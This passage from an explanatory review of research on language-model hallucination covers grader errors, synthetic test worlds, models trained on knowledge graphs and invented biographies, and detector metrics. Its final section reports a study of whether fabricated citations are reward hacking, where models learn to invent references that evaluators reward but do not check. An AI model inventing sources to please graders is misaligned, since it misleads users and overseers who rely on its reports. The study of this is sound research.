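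That level of accuracy isn't enough when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are false and a grader mislabels 10 per cent of both the true and the false ones. It will report a hallucination rate of

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

which is nearly three times the true rate.

The rate also depends on whether we count claims or whole answers. Liu and colleagues propose counting a whole answer as a hallucination if any claim in it is false, and Kalai and colleagues treat errors the same way in their proof. If a model writes biographies of 50 claims, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being false, its hallucination rate is 2 per cent counted by claim and 64 per cent counted by answer. Liu and colleagues also warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true" when splitting an answer into claims.

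### Proving that something doesn't exist

A grader can confirm that a book exists by finding it in a catalogue, but failing to find it may only mean that the catalogue is incomplete. If we treat a record such as a catalogue as a closed world, we assume it is complete and count any claim missing from it as false, whereas in an open world we count missing claims as unknown.

Ravichander and colleagues check software packages against Python's package index and references against Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. The index doesn't include every name that programmers can use. For example, the study gives rest_framework as an example of a hallucinated package, but it is a real package that the index lists as djangorestframework. Databases of academic literature are even less complete, so Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, searched several of them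 for similar titles before treating a work as nonexistent.

Asking about something impossible avoids much of this problem. Ravichander and colleagues made 1,500 pairs of well-known people whose lives didn't overlap and asked models about a supposed famous meeting between each pair. James Watt died before Friedrich Nietzsche was born, so no one needs to check historical records to know they never met. The grader still has to determine whether a reply accepts the false premise, and its labels matched human labels on only 83 per cent of the replies checked.

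### Worlds made by a program

Experimenters can avoid incomplete records by inventing the world. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, generate a fictional population and a short article about each person. Their program works as follows:

1. It builds family trees and a network of friendships.
2. It gives each person a job, a hobby and a date of birth that fits the family tree.
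3. It writes the articles from templates, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
4. It generates questions and uses the stored facts to work out every right answer.

In the last step, the researchers wrote the facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, along with rules such as one defining a nephew as a sibling's son. The program can then list everyone who is the nephew of a friend of a birdwatcher, even though the articles mention only immediate relatives. Llama 3.3 70B introduced factual errors in early trials, so the researchers didn't use a language model to write the articles.

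Changing facts about real people would be harder. If we moved Mozart's birth to 2025, we would also have to edit Beethoven's article to remove any suggestion that they met. A generated world is consistent from the start and can be new for every test, so a model can't have memorised it. Generating one with a million people takes less than four hours.

PhantomWiki puts its articles in the prompt or lets models search them, so it tests reading and reasoning more than memory. An experimenter who trained a model on the articles instead would know which facts the training data contained, how often each appeared, and which other facts followed from them. They could distinguish a fact missing from the data from a false statement in it, but would still have to test whether the model had retained the facts it was trained on.

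Testing a model on matched real and fictional worlds can help separate memory from reasoning. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), a study of agents trained in fictional worlds, uses two sets of questions from the SynthWorlds benchmark. Both sets have the same network of facts, but one names real people and things and the other names invented ones. A model that does better on the real version is probably drawing on what it learned in pretraining.

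Even in a generated world, researchers must decide how to score questions with several right answers, such as "Name a track on this album." Hron and colleagues accept any answer that the training data pair with the question, and leave out questions with more than 20 answers. Gong and colleagues instead ask for every answer and score the list.

A model may also deduce a fact missing from its training data. If the data include someone's date of birth but not their age, a model could work out the age correctly and still have its answer marked as a hallucination. Hron and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping all the facts about a subject together when they split their data into seen and unseen parts.

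The hardest answers to classify are those that nothing contradicts. Suppose the program that generates the synthetic data never gave a character a birthday, and the model answers "15 June". This is false in a closed world, where anything unrecorded counts as false, but unknown in an open one. If the program chose a birthday but left it out of the training data, the answer is either true or false, but the model could not have learned the birthday from that data. An experimenter studying confabulation should probably count all these unsupported answers, including lucky guesses, and report separately how many are false.

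*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulated rooms, chess positions and command-line sessions, and scores their replies with fixed rules instead of a model grader. In the simulated rooms, "can't determine" is the right answer when the model hasn't observed enough to answer a question, even if the simulator contains the missing fact.

In the simulated rooms, GPT-5.5's error rate was 0.1 per cent on questions that tested uncertainty and 25.3 per cent on questions about cause and effect. The researchers call both hallucinations, but a model that wrongly predicts where a fire will spread has made a reasoning error rather than filled a gap in its knowledge. The low error rate on uncertainty questions may depend on the setting, because models had more trouble deciding when to abstain in the command-line sessions.

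### Making fewer errors by saying less

Suppose we ask three models to list the ten tracks on an album. A model's error rate is the share of its listed titles that are wrong, and its coverage is the share of the album's tracks that it lists.

| Model | Right titles | Wrong titles | Error rate | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0% | 20% | 0.33 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
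| C | 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

Model A has the lowest error rate but leaves out eight tracks. F1, which Gong and colleagues use to score lists of answers, combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × (1 − error rate) × coverage / (1 − error rate + coverage)

Model B has the highest F1 but isn't the best choice for every purpose. If a right title earns one point and a wrong one loses three, A and B tie at two points each. With a higher penalty, A scores highest. Reporting error rate and coverage separately lets readers apply their own penalty.

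A model can have a high response rate but poor coverage. In Ravichander and colleagues' tests, the early open model Alpaca 7B answered 96 per cent of the programming prompts and invented no packages, but it seldom wrote useful programs. An error rate that leaves out refusals can also be misleading. GPT-3.5 had a hallucination score of 100 per cent on the prompts about impossible meetings, but it answered only 4 per cent of them.

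Coverage is easy to calculate for a generated world because the program has a full list of right answers. Nobody has a complete list of the true facts that a real person's biography could include. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure what a reply leaves out.

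## Language models trained on a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triplet, which consists of a subject, a predicate and an object. In this form, Einstein's birthday is

[Albert Einstein, date of birth, 14 March 1879]

Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models from scratch using only triplets from Google's Knowledge Graph. They put a special token before each subject, predicate and object to mark its role, in place of grammar. The models learned by next-token prediction, as in ordinary pretraining, but never saw a sentence, a question or a hedge. To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a predicate and had it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that subject and predicate.

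They also trained detectors, a second set of models that learn to spot false answers. To control what each kind of model had seen, they split the graph by subject into three parts:

| Part | Language model trains on it | Detector trains on it | Triplets at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | Yes | Yes | 556 million |
| Partially visible | Yes | No | 1.6 million |
| Invisible | No | No | 19,311 |

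The full-size visible set was used only for language models. Most results come from samples of 1 and 10 per cent, which contain about 6.5 million and 65 million triplets.

### Errors on facts the models had seen

The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), not counting those that represent individual tokens. On the 1 per cent sample, the largest and longest-trained model still gave a false answer about 5 per cent of the time when its training data contained the right one. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

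Each fact appeared only once in the data, so the models needed repeated passes through the data to learn it. Getting close to the lowest error rate for a given model size took 20 or more passes, whereas developers at the time usually made one or a few. Reaching an error rate of 5 per cent also took a model about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size, the size that makes the best use of a given amount of computing power according to a 2022 rule by Hoffmann and colleagues.

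For a fixed model size and number of passes over the data, more training data led to more errors, whereas more ordinary text usually leads to fewer. Hron and colleagues suggest that ordinary text repeats many facts and phrases, so additional text reinforces what a model has already learned, while every additional triplet is another fact to memorise.

Results from ordinary language models fit this explanation. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked them against several databases. Among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger models gave more accurate references, and accuracy was higher for topics with more published work. These two factors together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

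This partly fills a gap in Kalai and colleagues' explanation of invented references, which needed a measure of how often each reference appears in the training data. But the number of publications on a topic is only a rough substitute for that measure, because a popular topic has more references to learn as well as more repetition of the famous ones. The models could also choose which references to give.

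### Fewer errors, but fewer right answers

At a temperature of 1, a model samples tokens according to their probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the best model's error rate on seen facts from about 5% to about 1.5%.

Most of that model's errors at temperature 1 were therefore on questions it could answer correctly. The questions it got wrong at temperature 0 can account for at most 1.5 of the 5 percentage points, even if it got them all wrong again at temperature 1. The other 3.5 points must come from questions it answered correctly at temperature 0 but got wrong at temperature 1 because of random sampling.

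When Hron and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, lower temperatures raised precision, the share of answers that were right, but reduced recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave. At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer all 16 times, so when a question has several right answers, such as the ten tracks on an album, it can name at most one.

### Running out of memory

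A model can store only so much information, so one explanation for errors on seen facts is that there are too many of them. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for a simple case. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers that follow no pattern. The learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory. Then

error ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

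where δ*(B/M) is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve on the seen facts with B/M bits for each. The first term covers facts that the learner saw but stored imperfectly, and the second covers guesses about facts it never saw.

Suppose each question has ten possible answers and the learner has seen half of them. Storing an answer exactly takes log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits. With half that much memory per fact, the learner must get at least 26 per cent of the seen facts wrong. It will get 90 per cent of the unseen ones wrong, so its overall error rate will be at least 58 per cent.

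If the learner instead stored half of the seen facts exactly and guessed the rest, it would get 45 per cent of the seen facts wrong. Storing all of them imperfectly gives fewer errors but makes abstaining harder, because the learner has no separate group of forgotten facts on which to say "I don't know".

Wang, Xu and Guo fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented facts, training only a small set of added weights. With the number of added weights fixed, errors on those facts rose as the number of facts grew. Adding more weights let the model learn more facts before errors rose.

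Real training seems to use memory less efficiently than the theory allows. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity permits. They therefore removed some of the facts from an annotated version of Wikipedia. A model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

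But lack of memory probably doesn't explain why Hron and colleagues' largest model made errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) estimates that small models trained from scratch on random strings store about 2 bits per parameter. On the 1 per cent sample, the largest model had about 250 parameters per triplet, or roughly 500 bits at that rate. Storing a date within a century takes only about 15 bits, although the model also had to learn names. The smallest model had about half a parameter per triplet, or 1 bit, so it could not have stored everything.

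### Remembering and generalising

More passes through the training data helped the models recall its facts, but eventually made them worse at predicting unseen ones, especially at temperature 0. The best models got up to half of the unseen facts right, so some of those facts must be predictable from patterns in the graph. Hron and colleagues conclude that training a model to recall its data more reliably can make it worse at generalising.

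*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. The researchers trained models from scratch on a public knowledge graph with 310,116 triplets and tested them on missing triplets, with ten possible objects to choose from. In one version, they replaced every name and relation with a random number. After long training, performance on the missing triplets improved with model size up to a point and then got worse, even though the larger models fitted the training data better.

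They also generated graphs in which rules determined the missing facts, such as the rule that a person's father's father is their grandfather. Above a certain model size, the best result reached at any point in training was fairly stable, so stopping training early could avoid much of the damage. But stopping early to protect generalisation may leave the model without some of the arbitrary facts it needs to memorise.

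Storing information about rules can also leave a model less room for facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified world of rules and arbitrary facts. In the paper's experiments, adding facts that followed from rules didn't necessarily help models tell true arbitrary facts from false ones. Larger models had less difficulty both learning the rules and memorizing the arbitrary facts.

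### Whether larger models' errors are harder to detect

Hron and colleagues sampled five answers from each language model for every question in its training data and trained detectors to recognise the false ones. Some detectors judged a complete triplet, while others looked for the first wrong token. The simpler detectors added a new output layer to the language model and left the rest unchanged. The others retrained all the model's weights and generally worked better.

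Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, because one that never flags anything is 95 per cent accurate when 5 per cent of answers are false. The researchers therefore also used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. The area was smaller for larger language models, so the researchers concluded that larger models' errors, though fewer, are harder to detect.

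This conclusion is doubtful because the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common errors are. Hron and colleagues state that it doesn't, but *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a detector guessing at random has an area equal to the share of cases it is looking for. This area would be 0.5 if half the answers were false and 0.05 if 5 per cent were.

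A useful detector's precision also falls as false answers become rarer. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of false answers and 10 per cent of true ones. If half of all answers are false, 89 per cent of the flagged answers will be false. If only 5 per cent are false, this falls to 30 per cent, although the detector is just as good at telling false answers from true ones. Larger models' errors may still be harder to detect, but the precision-recall results alone can't establish this.

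Studies of ordinary models, by contrast, mostly find that hallucinations are easier to detect in larger models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares 25 models using AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. Scores rose from between 0.86 and 0.91 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters to almost 0.98 for the largest model, which has 70 billion. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports no measurable signal of hallucination inside its three smallest models.

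*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors did better on text from smaller models. The paper suggests that a larger model may state true facts that the detector's own model doesn't know. This difference in knowledge can't explain Hron and colleagues' result, because they built each detector from the language model it was judging. Their detectors also dealt only with facts in the language model's training data, while an ordinary model also makes errors about facts it never saw.

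### Models that have to answer

The knowledge-graph models learned from data with no prose, conversation or implied authors. They had no post-training, so human preferences and tests that reward guessing couldn't have affected them. None of their errors could count as imitative falsehoods either. They still produced false answers, which is good evidence that fabrication doesn't require any of these influences.

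The main objection is that the models had to answer, because every subject and predicate in training came with an object and no triplet contained "unknown". A model asked about an unseen person's birthday could only complete the pattern with a date. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), a later test of memory, has the same limitation, since the model must produce an object for any subject and relation it is given.

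This objection is strong for unseen facts, where the format alone explains why the model guessed. It is weaker for seen facts, because the training data contained a right answer and the format doesn't explain why the model produced a wrong one. An "unknown" option could have prevented some of these errors, but only if the model could detect when its answer was likely to be wrong. The detectors give some idea of how well it could have done this. Hron and colleagues treat the fully retrained detectors as an approximate upper limit on what fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" could achieve.

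Guo and Li address the objection more directly, because their models can reject a claim. In their theoretical setting, a model sees every true statement, anything else counts as false, and true statements are rare and follow no pattern. The model gives each statement a confidence score. If its memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to give every true statement the same high score and to give that score to a fraction q of the false ones too, where

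q = 2^(−bits of memory per true statement)

No cut-off can then remove the false statements without also removing the true ones. With 10 bits per true statement, q is about 1 in 1,000. A stranger has 365 possible birthdays, and if the model checked each one independently, it would accept at least one about 30 per cent of the time.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained very small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters and reject all others. In a model with one parameter per string, most false strings got scores near zero, but some scored as high as the true ones. Giving more weight to recognising true strings made the model accept more false ones.

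This experiment also answers a second objection to the knowledge-graph study, that people compiled the graph. They chose which facts to record, which predicates to use and what to call each subject, so the data still reflect human decisions. A program chose the random strings, so they contained nothing human to imitate.

However, Guo and Li's models only judged statements supplied to them, and were deliberately given little memory. At 30 bits per statement, the formula gives a false-acceptance rate of about one in a billion. A model that is free to reject claims can still accept false ones. How often an assistant invents answers for this reason depends on how much of its memory goes to arbitrary facts.

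## Language models trained on invented biographies

The knowledge-graph models weren't trained on sentences, so they can't show how a model learns facts from prose. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used a program to write biographies of 100,000 invented people. The program gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. It chose the first five at random, independently of one another, and set the city of work to the location of the employer's headquarters. Each biography had six sentences, and for each sentence the program picked one of about 50 templates and filled in the blanks. One typical sentence reads, "She completed her education with a focus on Communications."

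The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data therefore contained the answer to every test question, but only as part of a biography.

### Why the wording has to vary

When each person had a single fixed biography, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Training a larger model for longer didn't solve the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order.

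Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed soon after the person's name predicted the employer only about 2 per cent of the time, close to chance. Probing succeeded only at the word just before the employer. The model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birthday and this university works for Meta", and a question that gives only the name doesn't supply those cues. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

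A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when its training data contained the right one and it can still recite the sentence containing that answer. Neither a missing fact nor a false source explains this kind of error. Varying the wording of the biographies helps, and so does including questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining, which raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 per cent even with only one biography per person.

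In a follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used similar data to measure how much a model can store. They found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

### The no-knowledge baseline

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted the biographies to track what a model knows at each point in training. Their invented people also have six attributes, but where someone lives no longer depends on their employer, so no attribute reveals another. Every sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." Predicting the words after "native of" therefore tests whether the model knows the fact, without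 any fine-tuning. For each person and attribute, the researchers kept 5 of the 25 templates out of training and used them for testing, so a model couldn't do well just by remembering sentences.

The main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. It trained on about 32 newly generated biographies for each of 64,000 people.

The researchers compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest average loss a model can reach using only how common each value is, without information about any particular person. The loss for one attribute is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the true value.

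Suppose the biographies also stated whether each person prefers tea or coffee, and half the people prefer each. A model with no knowledge of individuals should give each drink a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of ln(2), or 0.69. The table shows what happens if the model favours one drink.

| Probability of the favoured drink | Loss if it is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss on unseen people |
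|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 |

A model can get close to zero loss on people it has learned about by giving the right drink a very high probability. For unseen people, the drink it gives the highest probability is right half the time, however high that probability is. Accuracy is therefore 50 per cent in every row, and only the loss shows the overconfidence.

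The same reasoning applies to attributes with more values. On unseen people,

average loss = baseline + average KL(overall distribution ‖ model's distribution)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the overall frequencies. It is zero only when they match. High confidence isn't a mistake in itself. If 90 per cent of people preferred tea, a 90 per cent probability for tea would be correct, and the baseline would be about 0.33.

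### General statistics, a plateau, then individual facts

The model learned in three phases. In the brief first phase, it learned how common each value was, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline. In the second, the loss stayed there and the model got almost no individual facts right. In the third, it gradually learned which values belonged to which people.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, possibly because a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the values belong to that person. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which fits this explanation. The three phases also appeared in larger models and in a model that used a recurrent network instead of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.

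Zucchet and colleagues thought that the model learned to attend to the person's name during the plateau. Until the model does this, an error in predicting a birthplace does little to change what it has stored about the name. To test this, they trained a reference model and saved copies at different stages. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention patterns of one of the saved copies.

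The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the early model attended to phrases such as "native of" instead of the name. The attention patterns therefore seem to be what holds learning back. Direct measurements also showed that attention to names increased during the plateau.

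### Confident errors about unseen people

The researchers also measured the model's loss on 16,000 people who weren't in the training data. Soon after the plateau, just as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline. The model had begun to give high probabilities to false values. It was still less confident about unseen people than about seen ones, so confidence could help detect some of these errors.

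The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved doesn't predict this overconfidence. A calibrated learner asked where an unseen person comes from would use the overall distribution and give each of the 800 cities in the data a probability of 1 in 800. The model behaved much like this during the plateau. Afterwards it became more confident and favoured particular cities, although its chance of being right about an unseen person was still 1 in 800.

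Strangers would also be easy to recognise from a calibrated learner's confidence, because it would give no city a probability above 1/800 for them. The real model is overconfident, which makes strangers harder to distinguish from people in its training data.

Lack of capacity probably isn't the cause. The six attributes carry about 59 bits per person, or 3.8 million bits for 64,000 people, which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. The small models that Guo and Li trained on random strings had far less spare capacity.

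The way the names are built may matter more. The program chose first and middle names from a list of 900 and last names from a list of 1,000. A person outside the training data therefore shares a first name with about 70 people in it and a last name with about 64. A network that looks up facts by name might respond to these partial matches and produce the city of someone with a similar name. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in the same network could make unfamiliar names harder to distinguish, but they haven't tested this.

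One objection is that the training data did little to discourage confident guesses about unfamiliar people. The population was fixed, whereas the text used to train ordinary models keeps introducing new people. After the early part of training, almost every biography was about someone who had already appeared, so the model could reduce its loss by treating every name as familiar. Such a model could be well calibrated on its training population and badly calibrated on everyone else.

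Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial answer. They gradually added people to the population during training, and this made little difference to the overconfidence. But it could only make a difference if the new people appeared often enough to affect the loss noticeably, and they describe this part of their work as preliminary.

### Learning new people and losing old ones

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original people dropped sharply within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the drop larger. The model still retained some of the old facts, and with longer training it learned the new ones.

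Overconfidence may contribute to the damage, because the model starts with confident false predictions about the new people and training has to undo them. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, helped the model recover much of what it had lost but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people the model had seen only rarely raised accuracy on them from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent without the sudden loss.

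The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the researchers looked for the cause of the forgetting in the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store facts. They trained a network with a single hidden layer to match each random list of numbers, which stood in for a name, with one of 30 values. Training it on new pairs caused the same kind of rapid forgetting, and replay again helped only partly. This network had no attention layers and saw no text, so this kind of forgetting doesn't depend on human writing. The result also fits the evidence from fine-tuning pretrained models that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

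### Which parts of the data are human

The biographies still reflect some human influence. The names, cities, universities and companies are real, and Zucchet and colleagues wrote the English templates with the help of a language model trained on human text. The biographies also follow a convention of supplying all six attributes, so none lists a person's birthplace as unknown.

This convention explains why a model completes "is a native of" with a city and doesn't hedge. It doesn't explain the overconfidence, because the templates were the same during the plateau, when the model's probabilities for strangers were close to the overall frequencies, and later, when those probabilities were not. A reader would have seen an equally assertive sentence at both stages.

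The program assigned cities to people at random, so the pairings don't reflect any human pattern. In one version of their data, Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the attributes with meaningless codes, in sentences that state a person's "ID 7" or "ID 2". Models stored about as much information per parameter as before. A similar dataset could show whether models are still overconfident about unfamiliar people when the data contains no real places or employers.

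### Biographies with gaps

A fairer test of abstention would include people whose attributes are missing, but how they go missing matters.

The simplest method is to delete the birthplace sentence for half of the people. This would test whether a model becomes overconfident about a missing detail when the person is familiar, which resembles Claude's mistake about Karpathy's paper. But a prompt ending in "is a native of" would still need a city to complete it, and the training text would have included no examples of abstaining.

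The program could instead write "The birthplace of James Frida Zhu is not on record" for a random half of the people. A calibrated learner would then give "not on record" a probability of 50 per cent for any stranger and divide the rest among the cities. The no-knowledge baseline for birthplace would fall from ln(800), or 6.68, to

ln(2) + ½ × ln(800) = 4.04

ignoring differences in wording. However, a model could memorise "not on record" as if it were an 801st city. It might then confidently abstain on some strangers and confidently name a city for others, with no good reason for the difference.

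A third version would keep introducing people who appear only once, all of whose attributes are "not on record". The model could then lower its loss by learning to abstain on unfamiliar names. The names have to be new each time, because a model that sees the same blank biographies repeatedly could memorise them instead. If the model still named cities for unfamiliar people with high confidence, the convention of supplying every attribute couldn't be the reason. If it abstained, the original overconfidence probably depended on the lack of such examples in the training data.

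No published study seems to have run this experiment with biographies, but several have used parts of it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trains a model on 2,000 invented people and gives 1,000 of them a second, contradictory biography, so the model has two answers instead of none. *UT-ACA* (2026) labels words in answers about invented biographies as correct, hallucinated or unknown. It uses the labels to train an uncertainty detector for long documents, not to teach a model what it failed to learn in pretraining.

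*I Don't Know* (2024) comes closer to the third version, although it uses ordinary text. It adds a special token that means "I don't know" and changes the pretraining objective so that the model shifts probability to this token when it would otherwise predict the wrong one. The model's abstentions therefore depend on its own errors rather than a writer's ignorance. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't link abstentions to the model's errors, so the experimenter has to build that link into the objective.

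Guo and Li also tested whether familiarity with real data changes the trade-off between remembering facts and accepting false ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained model, to accept either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and to reject all others. Either way, the model used about 14 to 22 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. The regularities of real ISBNs gave it no measurable advantage. This supports a statistical cause for errors about arbitrary facts, even in a model trained on a great deal of human text.

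*It's All Training* (2026) tests abstention in a model trained entirely on synthetic text. The model abstained on 67 per cent of 600 subjects outside the set its training text was built around, and on 20 per cent of those inside it. OLMoE, an open model trained on web text, abstained on only 7 per cent of the outside subjects. When the synthetic-text model did answer about outside subjects, its precision fell from 82 to 62 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap in abstention, because the two models' training text differed in many ways. Explicit examples of abstention could produce such a gap, as could a narrower range of subjects that makes unfamiliar ones easier to recognise.

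Even explicit examples may not prevent errors caused by partial matches. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations linked to something the model has learned about the subject from those without such a link. Models trained to refuse on 1,000 examples of the unlinked kind refused only 28 per cent of the time on the linked kind. If a model gives a stranger the birthplace of someone with a similar name, its internal activity may look more like recall than ignorance. The experiment with blank biographies could test this by comparing strangers whose names partly match those of people in the training data with strangers whose names don't.

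## Fabrication that follows document and conversation conventions

In the synthetic biographies, every person had a birthplace because the program always printed one. Human writing has more complex conventions. Scholars support their claims with references, and people usually answer the questions they are asked and describe the work they did to reach a result. Language models fabricate references, answers, and descriptions of work. A learner that had seen only serial numbers and random digits couldn't invent a journal article, so the form of these fabrications clearly comes from people. It is less clear whether human conventions also explain how often models fabricate.

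### Why a model might invent a reference

Early assistants often invented references. Naboulsi cites studies that found that 55 per cent of the references GPT-3.5 gave in answer to academic questions were invented, as were 18 per cent of GPT-4's. Commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering, still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues concede that many references appear repeatedly in training data, and they attribute invented references to poor model fit. If they are right, a model should invent references mainly when it can't recall real ones. The human-text account adds that a model gives references because scholarly text contains them. A base model was trained on the same text as the assistant built from it, so it should give references too.

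Naboulsi also tested whether post-training teaches models to fabricate. People and programs that evaluate answers may prefer ones with references but seldom look the references up, so an invented reference would score as well as a real one. This would be a case of reward hacking, scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.

### 900 questions about real and nonexistent works

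Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any responses. The 900 questions are split evenly among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 are about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are about works that don't exist. For the last group, Naboulsi searched four databases and rejected any candidate that partly matched a real title.

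Twelve open models answered the questions. They came from three families, Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B, which are built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B. Each family had a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version with added preference training, and the final release. Every model answered every question under four conditions:

- the question alone;
- the question and a request for at least two academic citations;
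- the question and a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources;
- the question and a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.

Naboulsi counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference. A response with no references counted as not fabricated, because leaving out a source is honest when the model can't recall one.

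### Post-trained models cite more

The table shows the share of responses with an invented reference, averaged over all the questions and prompts.

| Family | Base | Fine-tuned on examples | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |

For obscure works alone, Naboulsi's statistical model estimates the rate at 4.8 per cent for base models and 56.7 per cent for final ones. With three more models included, the estimates were 8.1 and 44.8 per cent.

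At least 60 per cent of the rise in each family had already happened after fine-tuning on example answers. This stage uses no reward, so a reward for well-sourced answers can't be the direct cause of most of the increase. It could be an indirect cause if the example answers came from models that had been rewarded for citing. Schulman's argument about fine-tuning fits this stage better. A model trained on answers whose references it doesn't know can learn to give references it hasn't stored.

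The base models had low fabrication rates largely because they cited less often. The OLMo base model cited something in 5 per cent of its responses, compared with 76 per cent for the final version. For the two Tülu families, the share rose from about 20 per cent to more than 80. Combining these figures with the fabrication rates gives the share of citing responses that contained an invented reference. It was about 64 per cent for OLMo both before and after post-training, and just under 50 per cent both times for Tülu 3 70B. For Tülu 3 8B, it rose from 44 to 66 per cent.

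The comparison is rough because base and final models didn't cite on the same questions. But it suggests that post-training mostly made the models give references more often, and in two of the three families the references were about as unreliable as before. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, when a calibrated learner is asked a question it has never seen answered, it invents an answer about as often as its training source gives one. Post-training seems to have raised this rate of answering when the answer is a reference.

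### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while leaving the model alone. These are the statistical model's estimates for the original twelve models:

| Models | Question alone | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Nine post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The request therefore raised fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 points relative to base models. The gap was at least 42 points in each of the three fields. With all fifteen models it was 41.5 points, and the increase among post-trained models was almost the same as before. The smaller gap came from one of the added models, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The raw rates for the four base models show how different it was:

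| Base model | Question alone | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Three of the four base models invented fewer references when asked for citations, although they were trained on the same scholarly text as the post-trained models built from them. Copying the genre of scholarly text therefore can't be the whole explanation for invented references, because if it were, all four base models should have invented more. Qwen's base model is an exception that Naboulsi can't explain. Its pretraining text may have included many instructions followed by answers, which would have given it some of the training that other models get in post-training.

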